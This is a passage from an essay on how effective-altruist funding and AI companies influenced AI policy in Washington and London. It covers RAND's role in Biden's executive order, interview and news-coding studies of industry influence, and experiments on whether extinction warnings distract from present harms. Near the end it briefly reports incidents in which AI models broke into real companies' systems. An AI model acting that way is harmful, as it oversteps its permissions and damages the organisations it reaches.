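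The fellows' work on computer chips is easier to trace. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One had supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped write the bill. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act.

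Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told the paper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". A foundation, not the industry, was paying for them, though the foundation's main donor had held shares in Anthropic. A person close to Horizon said that the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Too few fellows have stated their views publicly for either side to show what most of them believe.

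A second investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used government records. Jason Matheny, the founder of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined the White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from the centre. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million over three years, nearly all its income. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

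The records also weaken the accusation. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Researchers at the centre were proposing limits on China's access to chip technology in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so the company could not have commissioned those proposals. The centre's donors clearly helped to build expertise that shaped a major policy, and Anthropic gained from that policy. Buchanan says that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

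### RAND and Biden's executive order

Matheny became head of RAND, the research organisation, in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 and another $10.5 million that October, to be spent at his discretion (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*; Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for it, especially for the section on safety and security.

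RAND played down its role in the executive order. A spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and Fox News later quoted RAND as saying that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order, though its researchers had offered expertise. But Matheny had told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action" due the following week. The statements are compatible if his staff did the drafting. Either way, an organisation that had taken millions from the movement's largest funder had some influence over the text.

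RAND's Jeff Alstott published his proposals six weeks before the order, so we can check how much RAND influenced it. In September 2024 Cruz wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six" proposals. The comparison below uses the text of Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, and the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | The order |
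|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report the clusters; customer checks cover only foreign users |
| Developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations against theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have |
| Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of their own tests; nobody gains the power to hold a model back |
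| Companies can share safety problems without penalty | The reporting rules offer no such protection |
| Makers of synthetic DNA check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences (two recommendations) | Researchers with federal funding must buy from suppliers that screen |

Cruz overstated how closely the order matched Alstott's proposals. The order covered most of the subjects Alstott had raised and used his exact threshold for large models, which supports Politico's account. But it weakened his strictest proposals. Alstott had wanted the government to review frontier models much as it reviews rocket launches, while the order mostly required companies to report what they were doing. Even if RAND was working for Anthropic, it asked for stricter regulation of the company than the White House was willing to impose.

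Matheny had a serious conflict of interest, because he was one of Anthropic's first trustees while his staff were advising on rules for companies like it. He left the Trust in December 2023, after the order was finished, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz's letter was therefore out of date when it called him a trustee nine months later.

Cruz also argued that the order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". The main threshold makes that unlikely, since Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet built, and a start-up would have had to spend enormous sums to reach it. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower and could have applied to a small firm or a university laboratory. This is the only provision that gives Cruz's claim much support, but it has an obvious safety purpose, and the big labs did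 not specialise in such models.

Contrary to what the weakening claim would predict, the order also addressed present harms, with separate parts on civil rights, workers and privacy. RAND's involvement in the security section did not displace them, and Cruz attacked the order partly because he saw it as a tool for policing misinformation and bias.

### London's turn to extreme risks

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that ruled out new AI legislation for the time being and left oversight to existing regulators. Two months later hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI. By the time the summit opened, he was warning of catastrophic risks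 to humanity, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

In September 2023, Politico's Laurie Clarke reported that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans. People linked to the movement did have access. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called for a slower race to "God-like AI", chaired a new £100 million government taskforce. Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, though the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency also sat on it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) noted that Hogarth had a formal duty to declare conflicts of interest and asked what rules applied to the rest of the group. The question was fair, because the taskforce would test the products of companies its advisers knew well.

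At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration. Several labs agreed to let governments test new models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first public body of its kind. Sunak did not propose a law and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of extinction in 2023 often drew attention away from the harms companies were already causing, and that the apparent agreement on rules then disappeared. Britain partly fits this description, because the government took up the movement's concern about extinction and spent public money on it, while companies made only voluntary promises. But the white paper came before Sunak's change of tone, so fear of extinction cannot explain why he had no bill. At most, it made the lack of a bill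 easier to defend, because the government could point to a summit and an institute as evidence that it was acting.

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models. *Code Dependency* (Shearer and Davies, 2025) describes how the government instead issued an action plan in January 2025 that treated AI as critical to economic growth and called for British companies to challenge Silicon Valley. In February the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and it had still not introduced the promised bill. The institute has survived changes of emphasis under two prime ministers and is probably the movement's most durable achievement in Britain. It lets officials find out for themselves what the labs are building, which a company trying to avoid scrutiny would not have chosen.

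In late 2024 Senator Cruz asked the Justice Department to examine whether foreign organisations had broken the law by failing to register as foreign agents. He singled out GovAI, the British institute that later assessed Anthropic's scaling policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says that GovAI had lobbied federal lawmakers and officials and co-hosted a policy conference in San Francisco. This shows that GovAI tried to influence American policy, but not that it acted for a foreign government or a lab.

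### Washington after January 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which RAND had helped to shape, on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued, but the people and the funding remained. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $2.5 million in May 2025, again to spend at Matheny's discretion (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). Horizon says that more than 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time government or policy jobs. A 2026 notice from Rutgers University lists the White House and the Department of War, which posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", among the places that have taken Horizon fellows.

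By then, David Sacks was regularly criticizing the movement's funding. In response, Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that much of its work focuses on science and technology because progress in them has greatly improved people's lives, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about AI's risks. It described its AI grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Horizon's placements give some support to the claim of nonpartisanship, since most of those the Examiner counted in Congress were with Republicans.

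On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own AI order. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, so that officials can look for dangerous hacking abilities. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) says the White House withdrew it after the president worried about competition with China. The final order also forbids any licensing or approval requirement, which Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes as more favourable to industry.

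The order resembles Alstott's proposal in one respect, since officials would examine models before the public could use them. No reporting connects effective altruists to its text, and the hacking skills of the newest models are enough to explain it. The movement may have helped make early government testing a familiar idea, but the decision to adopt a voluntary version was made by an administration that despised the movement.

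### Campaign groups and hidden donors

With Republicans in control of Washington, some people who feared AI looked for allies on the right. The campaign group Humans First recruited Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's War Room programme, as a co-founder. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

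The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement that the "Effective Altruist (EA) left" had built to censor AI. Part of this is true. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for the group, told NBC News in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which the group would repay from donations. The center has received millions from effective altruist organisations.

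The rest of the accusation is weaker. The center says that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", and its director, Dan Hendrycks, has attacked the philosophy he associates with the movement. Allen says he has worked on the subject for years and that nobody will tell him what to say. Asking officials to inspect models before release is also not obviously a plan for censorship. Supporters had a good reason to want to know about the loan, but it does not make Bannon's hostility to AI companies less genuine.

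Public First Action, which received Anthropic's $40 million, has a more serious problem with disclosure. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it did not have to name. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that money came from effective altruists, lab employees, or people with no tie to either. The practice is legal and common in American politics, but hard to defend in a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open. The criticism carries more weight because Transformer generally favours stronger AI rules.

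Opponents have produced much larger figures. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, and the New York Post used the number to illustrate spending by "doomers". Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's article deceptive. The figure is not a credible measure of spending on AI, because Coefficient Giving funds many other causes and the total almost certainly includes a great deal of money for fighting problems like malaria and lead poisoning. The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, without making clear who funds his side. His group belongs to the Leading the Future network, which AI investors and OpenAI's president finance.

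### Whose rules they asked for

If donors paid these policy staff to serve the labs, the staff's proposals should resemble what the labs wanted at the time. The resemblance is closest on chip export controls, which Anthropic supports and which hold back its Chinese competitors. But the controls also cost Nvidia sales, and OpenAI has stopped backing them, so they do not serve the AI industry as a whole. Proposals for licensing also match, but only for 2023, since Altman had dropped the idea by 2025.

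Campaigners were well ahead of the companies in calling for dangerous models to be held back. Alstott proposed it in September 2023. The following summer, Anthropic pressed for a milder version of SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's action fund was co-sponsoring, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill outright. Anthropic did not publicly propose that the government be able to block models until June 2026, so it adopted a version of the campaigners' position almost three years after Alstott's proposal. This sequence suggests that the campaigners were not a front for the company, since a front group would normally follow its sponsor's position.

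The labs might still benefit from demands they oppose. A law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans looks modest beside one that requires official approval, and a governor who has vetoed the stricter bill may feel obliged to sign the milder one. Something like this may have happened in California, where SB 53 followed the failure of SB 1047. But the benefit would have been accidental, since no lab had asked for the stricter bill.

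## Interviews and coded news reports on industry influence

Two groups of researchers have tried to study industry influence more systematically than by citing bills and grants, which a critic can pick to suit an argument. One group interviewed people who work on AI policy, and the other checked 100 news articles against a list of tactics. The interviewers had ties to RAND, which has taken millions from effective altruism's largest funder, while the team that coded the articles is closer to AI ethics, so any point on which they agree deserves some weight.

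### Seventeen interviews

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews that Kevin Wei held in January and February 2024. He did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, five were researchers, six came from American think tanks, advocacy groups or a foundation, and four came from think tanks in Europe and Britain. Wei showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

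| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and the work of trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research and control the computing power that it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise flattering examples |
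| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to people who build AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor articles and host events with news organisations |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Investors promise campaign money, and companies offer speaking invitations |

The interview counts show what experts had noticed, which may differ from what works. They are also dated, since experts described donations as important in only four interviews, two years before large amounts of AI money went into the 2026 midterms.

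Most interviewees feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that put the duties on businesses using a model instead of on its developer, as OpenAI had requested in Europe. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

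Only three interviews touched on the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies had little to protect because they had not yet commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown since. The other, an economist, thought barriers to entry irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about start-ups that want to train frontier models, but it doesn't apply to small companies that build on somebody else's open model. The interviews are only modest evidence against the entrenchment claim, because Wei did not interview the start-up founders and investors who usually make it.

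Some interviewees also tried to explain why a company would ask for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. A think-tank leader said that some people in the industry sincerely support regulation, but that more self-interested actors can co-opt their positions, "accidentally or purposely". The think-tank leader's remark is close to Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, and no one in the published interviews came closer to describing effective altruism as cover.

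### Steering attention between risks

The experts described companies distracting people from important issues, but not by using fear of extinction. If companies used that fear to distract lawmakers, the experts should have noticed it as a form of agenda-setting. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies keep discussion on the text and images their models produce, and away from policing, military use and surveillance. According to the researcher, when somebody raises those uses, the companies reply that they have nothing to do with them. Another complaint was that companies treat demographic diversity in generated pictures as the main test of ethical AI, when it is a tiny part of the problem. In that example, a company uses one AI ethics concern to avoid the larger questions that AI ethics researchers ask.

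Interviewees also said that companies like to argue about technical details. One compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more statistics and can always produce others. Such arguments can push out groups that have a political stake in the outcome but no engineers. Much safety research is technical, so a debate about how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities could push out these groups even if everyone involved was sincere.

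The clearest link to safety is through voluntary promises. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the commitments that several companies made to the White House in 2023 as examples of self-regulation that can set the agenda for law. Experts worried that such announcements persuade officials that companies are already being thoughtful. That worry supports the mechanism Yew and Judge proposed, although Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

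Companies arguing against regulation most often told officials that America must beat China, that safety rules would slow innovation, and that open-source software drives economic growth. These arguments were not about extinction. Some executives even dismissed the fear of it, telling officials that people who really understand how AI works know there is no reason to be afraid, which is the opposite of using extinction as a distraction.

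None of the published quotations mentions extinction, but this is limited evidence of what interviewees thought, partly because of how the researchers grouped the answers. Wei and colleagues report that when Wei asked what regulation should achieve, some version of preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and fairness and equity in three. "Harm prevention" could include both a biased hiring system and a catastrophe, so the counts can't show whether one concern was crowding out the other. One interviewee spoke of a "battle for the soul of AI regulation", and several worried that lawmakers would emphasise some goals at the expense of others.

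Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose Technology and Security Policy Center ran the project with money from "gifts from RAND supporters" whom the paper does not name. He began his interviews a month after Politico reported on RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order. An expert who thought that talk of extinction was distorting policy might have hesitated to say so to a RAND researcher. But Wei and colleagues quote severe critics of the AI industry at length, which suggests that interviewees spoke fairly freely.

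A bigger limitation is that the researchers asked only about companies. They acknowledge that other special interests influence policy in different ways and cite Ahmed and colleagues' research on the AI safety community as an example. Their interviews therefore can't show whether effective altruist donors changed what Congress talked about.

Ties between companies and academics extended beyond safety research. The AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group at a leading conference on fairness in AI, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had.

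### One hundred news articles

In work led by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, Abeba Birhane and six co-authors drew up their list of 27 tactics from earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions about the news. The tactics include lobbying, bribery and "playing victim", which means publicly complaining about unfair rules. The team then looked for these tactics in two sets of articles.

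The team drew the first 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum because they dealt with corporate influence. For the other 75, the team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy in America, Britain and the European Union during three periods: around the 2023 British summit and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, around the 2024 Seoul summit, and around the 2025 Paris summit. From the 24,629 results, the team kept only Reuters articles, because a comparison of news sites had rated Reuters most reliable. Keeping only those with certain words in the headline left 683. The team then chose 181 relevant articles by hand and sampled 75 of them.

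Two members of the team separately read each article and marked the tactics they saw. They chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles, some of the same tactics for 44, and none of the same tactics for 35. Exact agreement is difficult when there are 27 tactics and an article may contain several, but complete disagreement on a third of the articles shows that the task required considerable judgment.

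The pairs discussed each disagreement, compared the passages they had marked, and settled on a final list. They dropped a tactic if either reader still found the evidence insufficient. One article, for example, reported that the French company Mistral had formed a partnership with a German defence start-up, apparently to build ties with the German government. One reader marked this as economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat, so it rewrote the definition and removed the label.

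This procedure corrected mistakes and clarified the definitions. But the final labels came from discussion and nobody repeated the work independently, so another pair of readers might have reached a different result. The total of 249 instances is therefore one team's considered judgment.

The total also depends on the mix of articles. The 25 forum articles contained 79 instances, about 3.2 each, while the 75 Reuters articles contained 170, about 2.3 each. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Eleven of the Reuters articles contained no tactics.

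Not every instance in the study is a case of industry capturing a law. The most common category after attempts to shape public debate was evasion of existing law, such as breaking or misreading rules on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. A company that trains a model on pirated books may well have broken the law without influencing the people who wrote it. The AI Accountability Lab states that its study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. That caution fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency.

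### The arguments in the articles

The team also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify these tactics and sorted them into 11 recurring types. Of the 100 articles, 49 contained at least one. The most common were the claim that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15), followed by the national interest, including the race with other countries, and then competitiveness (12). Rarer arguments included that lawmakers don't understand technology, that innovation should come before regulation, and that companies can regulate themselves.

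None of the 11 is about extinction or catastrophe. The team had no reason to overlook such an argument, since many AI ethics researchers suspect that companies use it as a distraction. The first period also included the Bletchley summit, when governments were discussing extreme risks more than ever before. The arguments the team found closely match those Wei's interviewees had heard. Both studies support the part of the weakening claim that says companies resist binding rules, but they suggest that companies usually do so with the same arguments about growth and foreign competition that other industries use.

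Safety appears among the tactics. The team defines "ethics washing" as posing as a guardian of ethics, transparency, accountability or safety without meaningful action. A lab that published a safety framework and then ignored it would qualify. "Hyping technologies" means promoting what AI can do on the basis of speculation, which could cover a warning that the next model might escape human control. But the first category combines promises about catastrophe with promises about fairness, and the second would also include a boast about curing cancer, so neither can be used to measure how often fear of extinction helped a company.

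The Reuters articles contained an average of about two tactics each around the first two summits and about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. This rise is weak evidence that talk of extinction was not the industry's main cover. Washington and London had lost interest in such talk by then, which might have made influence harder if the industry had mainly relied on it. However, each average rests on only 16 to 33 articles, and Trump's return alone could explain the rise.

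### What a Reuters sample can miss

The choice of articles made warnings of extinction harder to find. The headline filter selected for words such as "OpenAI", "Google", "Musk", "summit" and "antitrust", but not "Anthropic", "safety" or "risk", so it would have excluded a report headlined "Anthropic warns of catastrophic AI risk". The periods also left out important events. Altman's request for licences and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came in the spring of 2023, before the first period began, and the main fight over California's SB 1047 took place between the second and third periods.

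The numbers are small as well. Suppose that people had used extinction as an excuse in one of every 20 relevant articles from the months around Bletchley. The sample contains 26 articles from that period, and the chance that none of them would include the excuse is

0.95^26 = 26 per cent.

Even a larger sample might not detect distraction, because the readers were looking for arguments that somebody had made. The alleged harm is partly an omission, and news agencies report what happened. For example, the readers can mark a sentence in which an executive says that rules will kill innovation, but they have no such sentence to mark if ministers spend two days on biological weapons and never discuss software that decides who receives welfare benefits.

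Advocacy was named as one of the most important channels of influence in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews, yet lobbying appeared in only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. AI companies do lobby, and the sample nearly missed it, so the lack of coverage of a subtler effect is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

### Comments to federal agencies

A company's written comments to a regulator are a more direct record of what it wants officials to believe than interviews or news reports. American agencies usually invite such comments before they make a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

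There was little sign in the comments that businesses were flooding officials with information. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. This agrees with Wei's interviews, in which nine experts described companies controlling or withholding information but only one described them flooding officials with it.

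Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups draw on many kinds of source. That is too generous, since a campaign group can cite 50 papers that all support its own side, and the researchers did not examine how anyone used citations. They also put all civil society groups in one category, so their results do not distinguish groups that campaign about extinction from those that campaign about discrimination. Coding the arguments in the comments could still help to test the weakening claim, because it would show whether the companies that mention catastrophe also ask for lighter duties.

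The study is somewhat relevant to Yew and Judge's worry that labs produce the evidence officials use to judge them. In it, 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of all organisations' citations of their own work. Ten were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

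## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms? Experiments, polls and attention data

Experiments can test one part of the weakening claim, that fear of extinction draws concern away from the harm AI already does. Researchers can show warnings of extinction to some people and not others, then ask both groups about discrimination or lost jobs. News reports and interviews seldom show what people would have discussed if nobody had mentioned extinction, and experiments come closer to showing it.

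### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

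One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems, how likely those problems were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses.

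The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the last column uses their correction for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
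| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, and most measures of concern about immediate harm stayed level or rose slightly. The exception was the May result on impact, which fell, as it would if the distraction argument were right. The larger June experiment did not reproduce that fall. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so they allow for a fall of up to 0.2 but not one as large as May's. Unlike the June experiment, the May one included Britons and had each participant rate only one randomly chosen statement of each kind.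 Either difference might explain the May result, or it may have been chance.

Participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate ones, although human extinction would be far worse than misinformation. Many were probably using the scale to say that a harm was serious, without comparing it with others, which is a reason not to rely much on either impact result.

People can also give both kinds of harm nine out of ten, so the ratings show whether concern about discrimination fell, but not which problem a person would want the government to deal with first. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms and whether they supported AI regulation, but the article's main text doesn't include the results. By 2024, the participants had also lived through a year of public warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who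 had probably heard the message before.

Hoes concluded cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* was less careful, saying the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments support that only for ordinary readers in the first few minutes after reading. But the post makes a fair point that Hoes was unlikely to be biased towards defending the fear, since she had called it "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results.

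### Other tests of warnings

Most other experiments test whether warnings persuade people, which is an assumption of the distraction argument. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. Describing AI in human terms made little difference to their views. But views changed substantially among the 97 participants who read articles about severe dangers, including one article that compared AI to nuclear weapons. That packet covered major social harms as well as catastrophe, so the result does not show what a warning about extinction alone would do.

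News coverage can also raise concern about extinction. *AI x risk in the news*, which reports a set of earlier tests, found that items from CNN and the Economist raised average concern about existential risk from AI by 1.5 points, while a Fox News video raised it by 0.7.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring priorities. In October 2025 the researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times. The 18 messages covered six themes, and the researchers wanted to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Messages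 about weapons of mass destruction did better, so people were not rejecting everything catastrophic.

This result makes it hard to believe that the public is so gripped by extinction that it forgets everything else. It doesn't show whether hearing about extinction weakens the appeal of a message about jobs, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not vary what people had heard beforehand. They also have a purpose of their own, since they take extinction seriously and want strong regulation. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those subjects work better. If campaigners follow that advice, their fear of extinction will lead them to publicize present harms more, though they may still write their bills to prevent catastrophe.

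Experiments on regulation do not always separate fear of extinction from fear of present harms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between pairs of proposed rules, some meant to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" and others to promote innovation. Someone who prefers the safety rules could be thinking of a biased hiring system or a machine takeover.

### Searches, grants and bills

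Warnings of extinction became major news in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training on 22 March, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. If the warnings had drawn attention away from present harms, we would expect people to have searched less for those harms, and donors and lawmakers to have neglected them.

Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose after that spring, while searches for autonomous weapons fell. A simple statistical model of searches for 14 topics, people and organisations concerned with present harms tries to remove the effect of growing interest in AI generally. In this model, interest in extinction is associated with fewer searches for copyright and AI ethics, and with more searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased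 software. There is no clear effect on the other ten. Copyright is a poor measure because most people who search for it are not thinking about AI.

Money for work on present harms also increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the second half of 2023.

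Later search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched for "AI extinction", even around the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through two years of warnings about extinction, until press reports of a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots, prompted people to search for it in late August 2025.

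None of this rules out distraction, because two subjects can grow together while one holds the other back. Imagine a newspaper that publishes 100 articles a month about AI, 20 of them about discrimination. ChatGPT appears, and the paper is soon publishing 500, of which 60 are about discrimination. Coverage of discrimination has tripled. But if it would have kept its one-fifth share without the talk of extinction, the paper would have published

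500 × 0.20 = 100 articles,

and extinction has cost the subject 40. On the other hand, perhaps the paper would have published only 250 articles about AI if nobody had been frightened. A fifth of those is 50, so the fear has added ten. The newspaper's archive contains the same 60 articles in either case.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar problem for the claim that fear of AI attracted investment. Both fear and investment increased after ChatGPT's release, and critics who make this claim have to rule out the simplest explanation, which is that the product attracted the investment and the investment then made people more afraid.

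The grants are also ambiguous because some foundations may have given more in response to a belief that talk of extinction was crowding out work on present harms. In that case the warnings did increase funding for that work, but only because donors were trying to correct a distraction.

### What Americans say they fear

In the Politico poll of September 2026, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. Without the moderate answers, the total falls to 37 per cent. Public First, the London firm that surveyed the 2,064 adults, shares its name with an American campaign network that favours AI safeguards.

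Other wordings give quite different figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future systems could "potentially threaten human survival". Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, taken a few months earlier, in which only 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. These results can all be right, because people can easily be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. Pollsters can also lower the figures by the way they introduce a question. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) described such dangers as "long term or hypothetical" in its questionnaire and added that some experts thought them exaggerated.

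The public worries about ordinary harms from AI as well as extinction. In April 2026, 63 per cent of voters told Fox News that AI hurts privacy and 13 per cent that it helps, while 56 per cent said it hurts job creation and 21 per cent that it helps (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). After a month of warnings from the heads of the labs, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

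When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. But the question does not separate present harms from catastrophe, since the first option would include a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

Changes over time are a better test of distraction. In late September, 53 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Everyday worry did not fall between the two polls, a period that included Coxon's resignation and the labs' new warnings. But two polls are weak evidence of a trend, and several incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems may have kept that worry high.

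Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). A 2025 poll by EPIC, an energy research institute at the University of Chicago, found Democrats more worried than Republicans about AI's effect on the environment (EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). The people whose fear of extinction has grown most thus seem to overlap with those who worry more about at least one present harm, which fits the idea that a general distrust of AI produces both worries.

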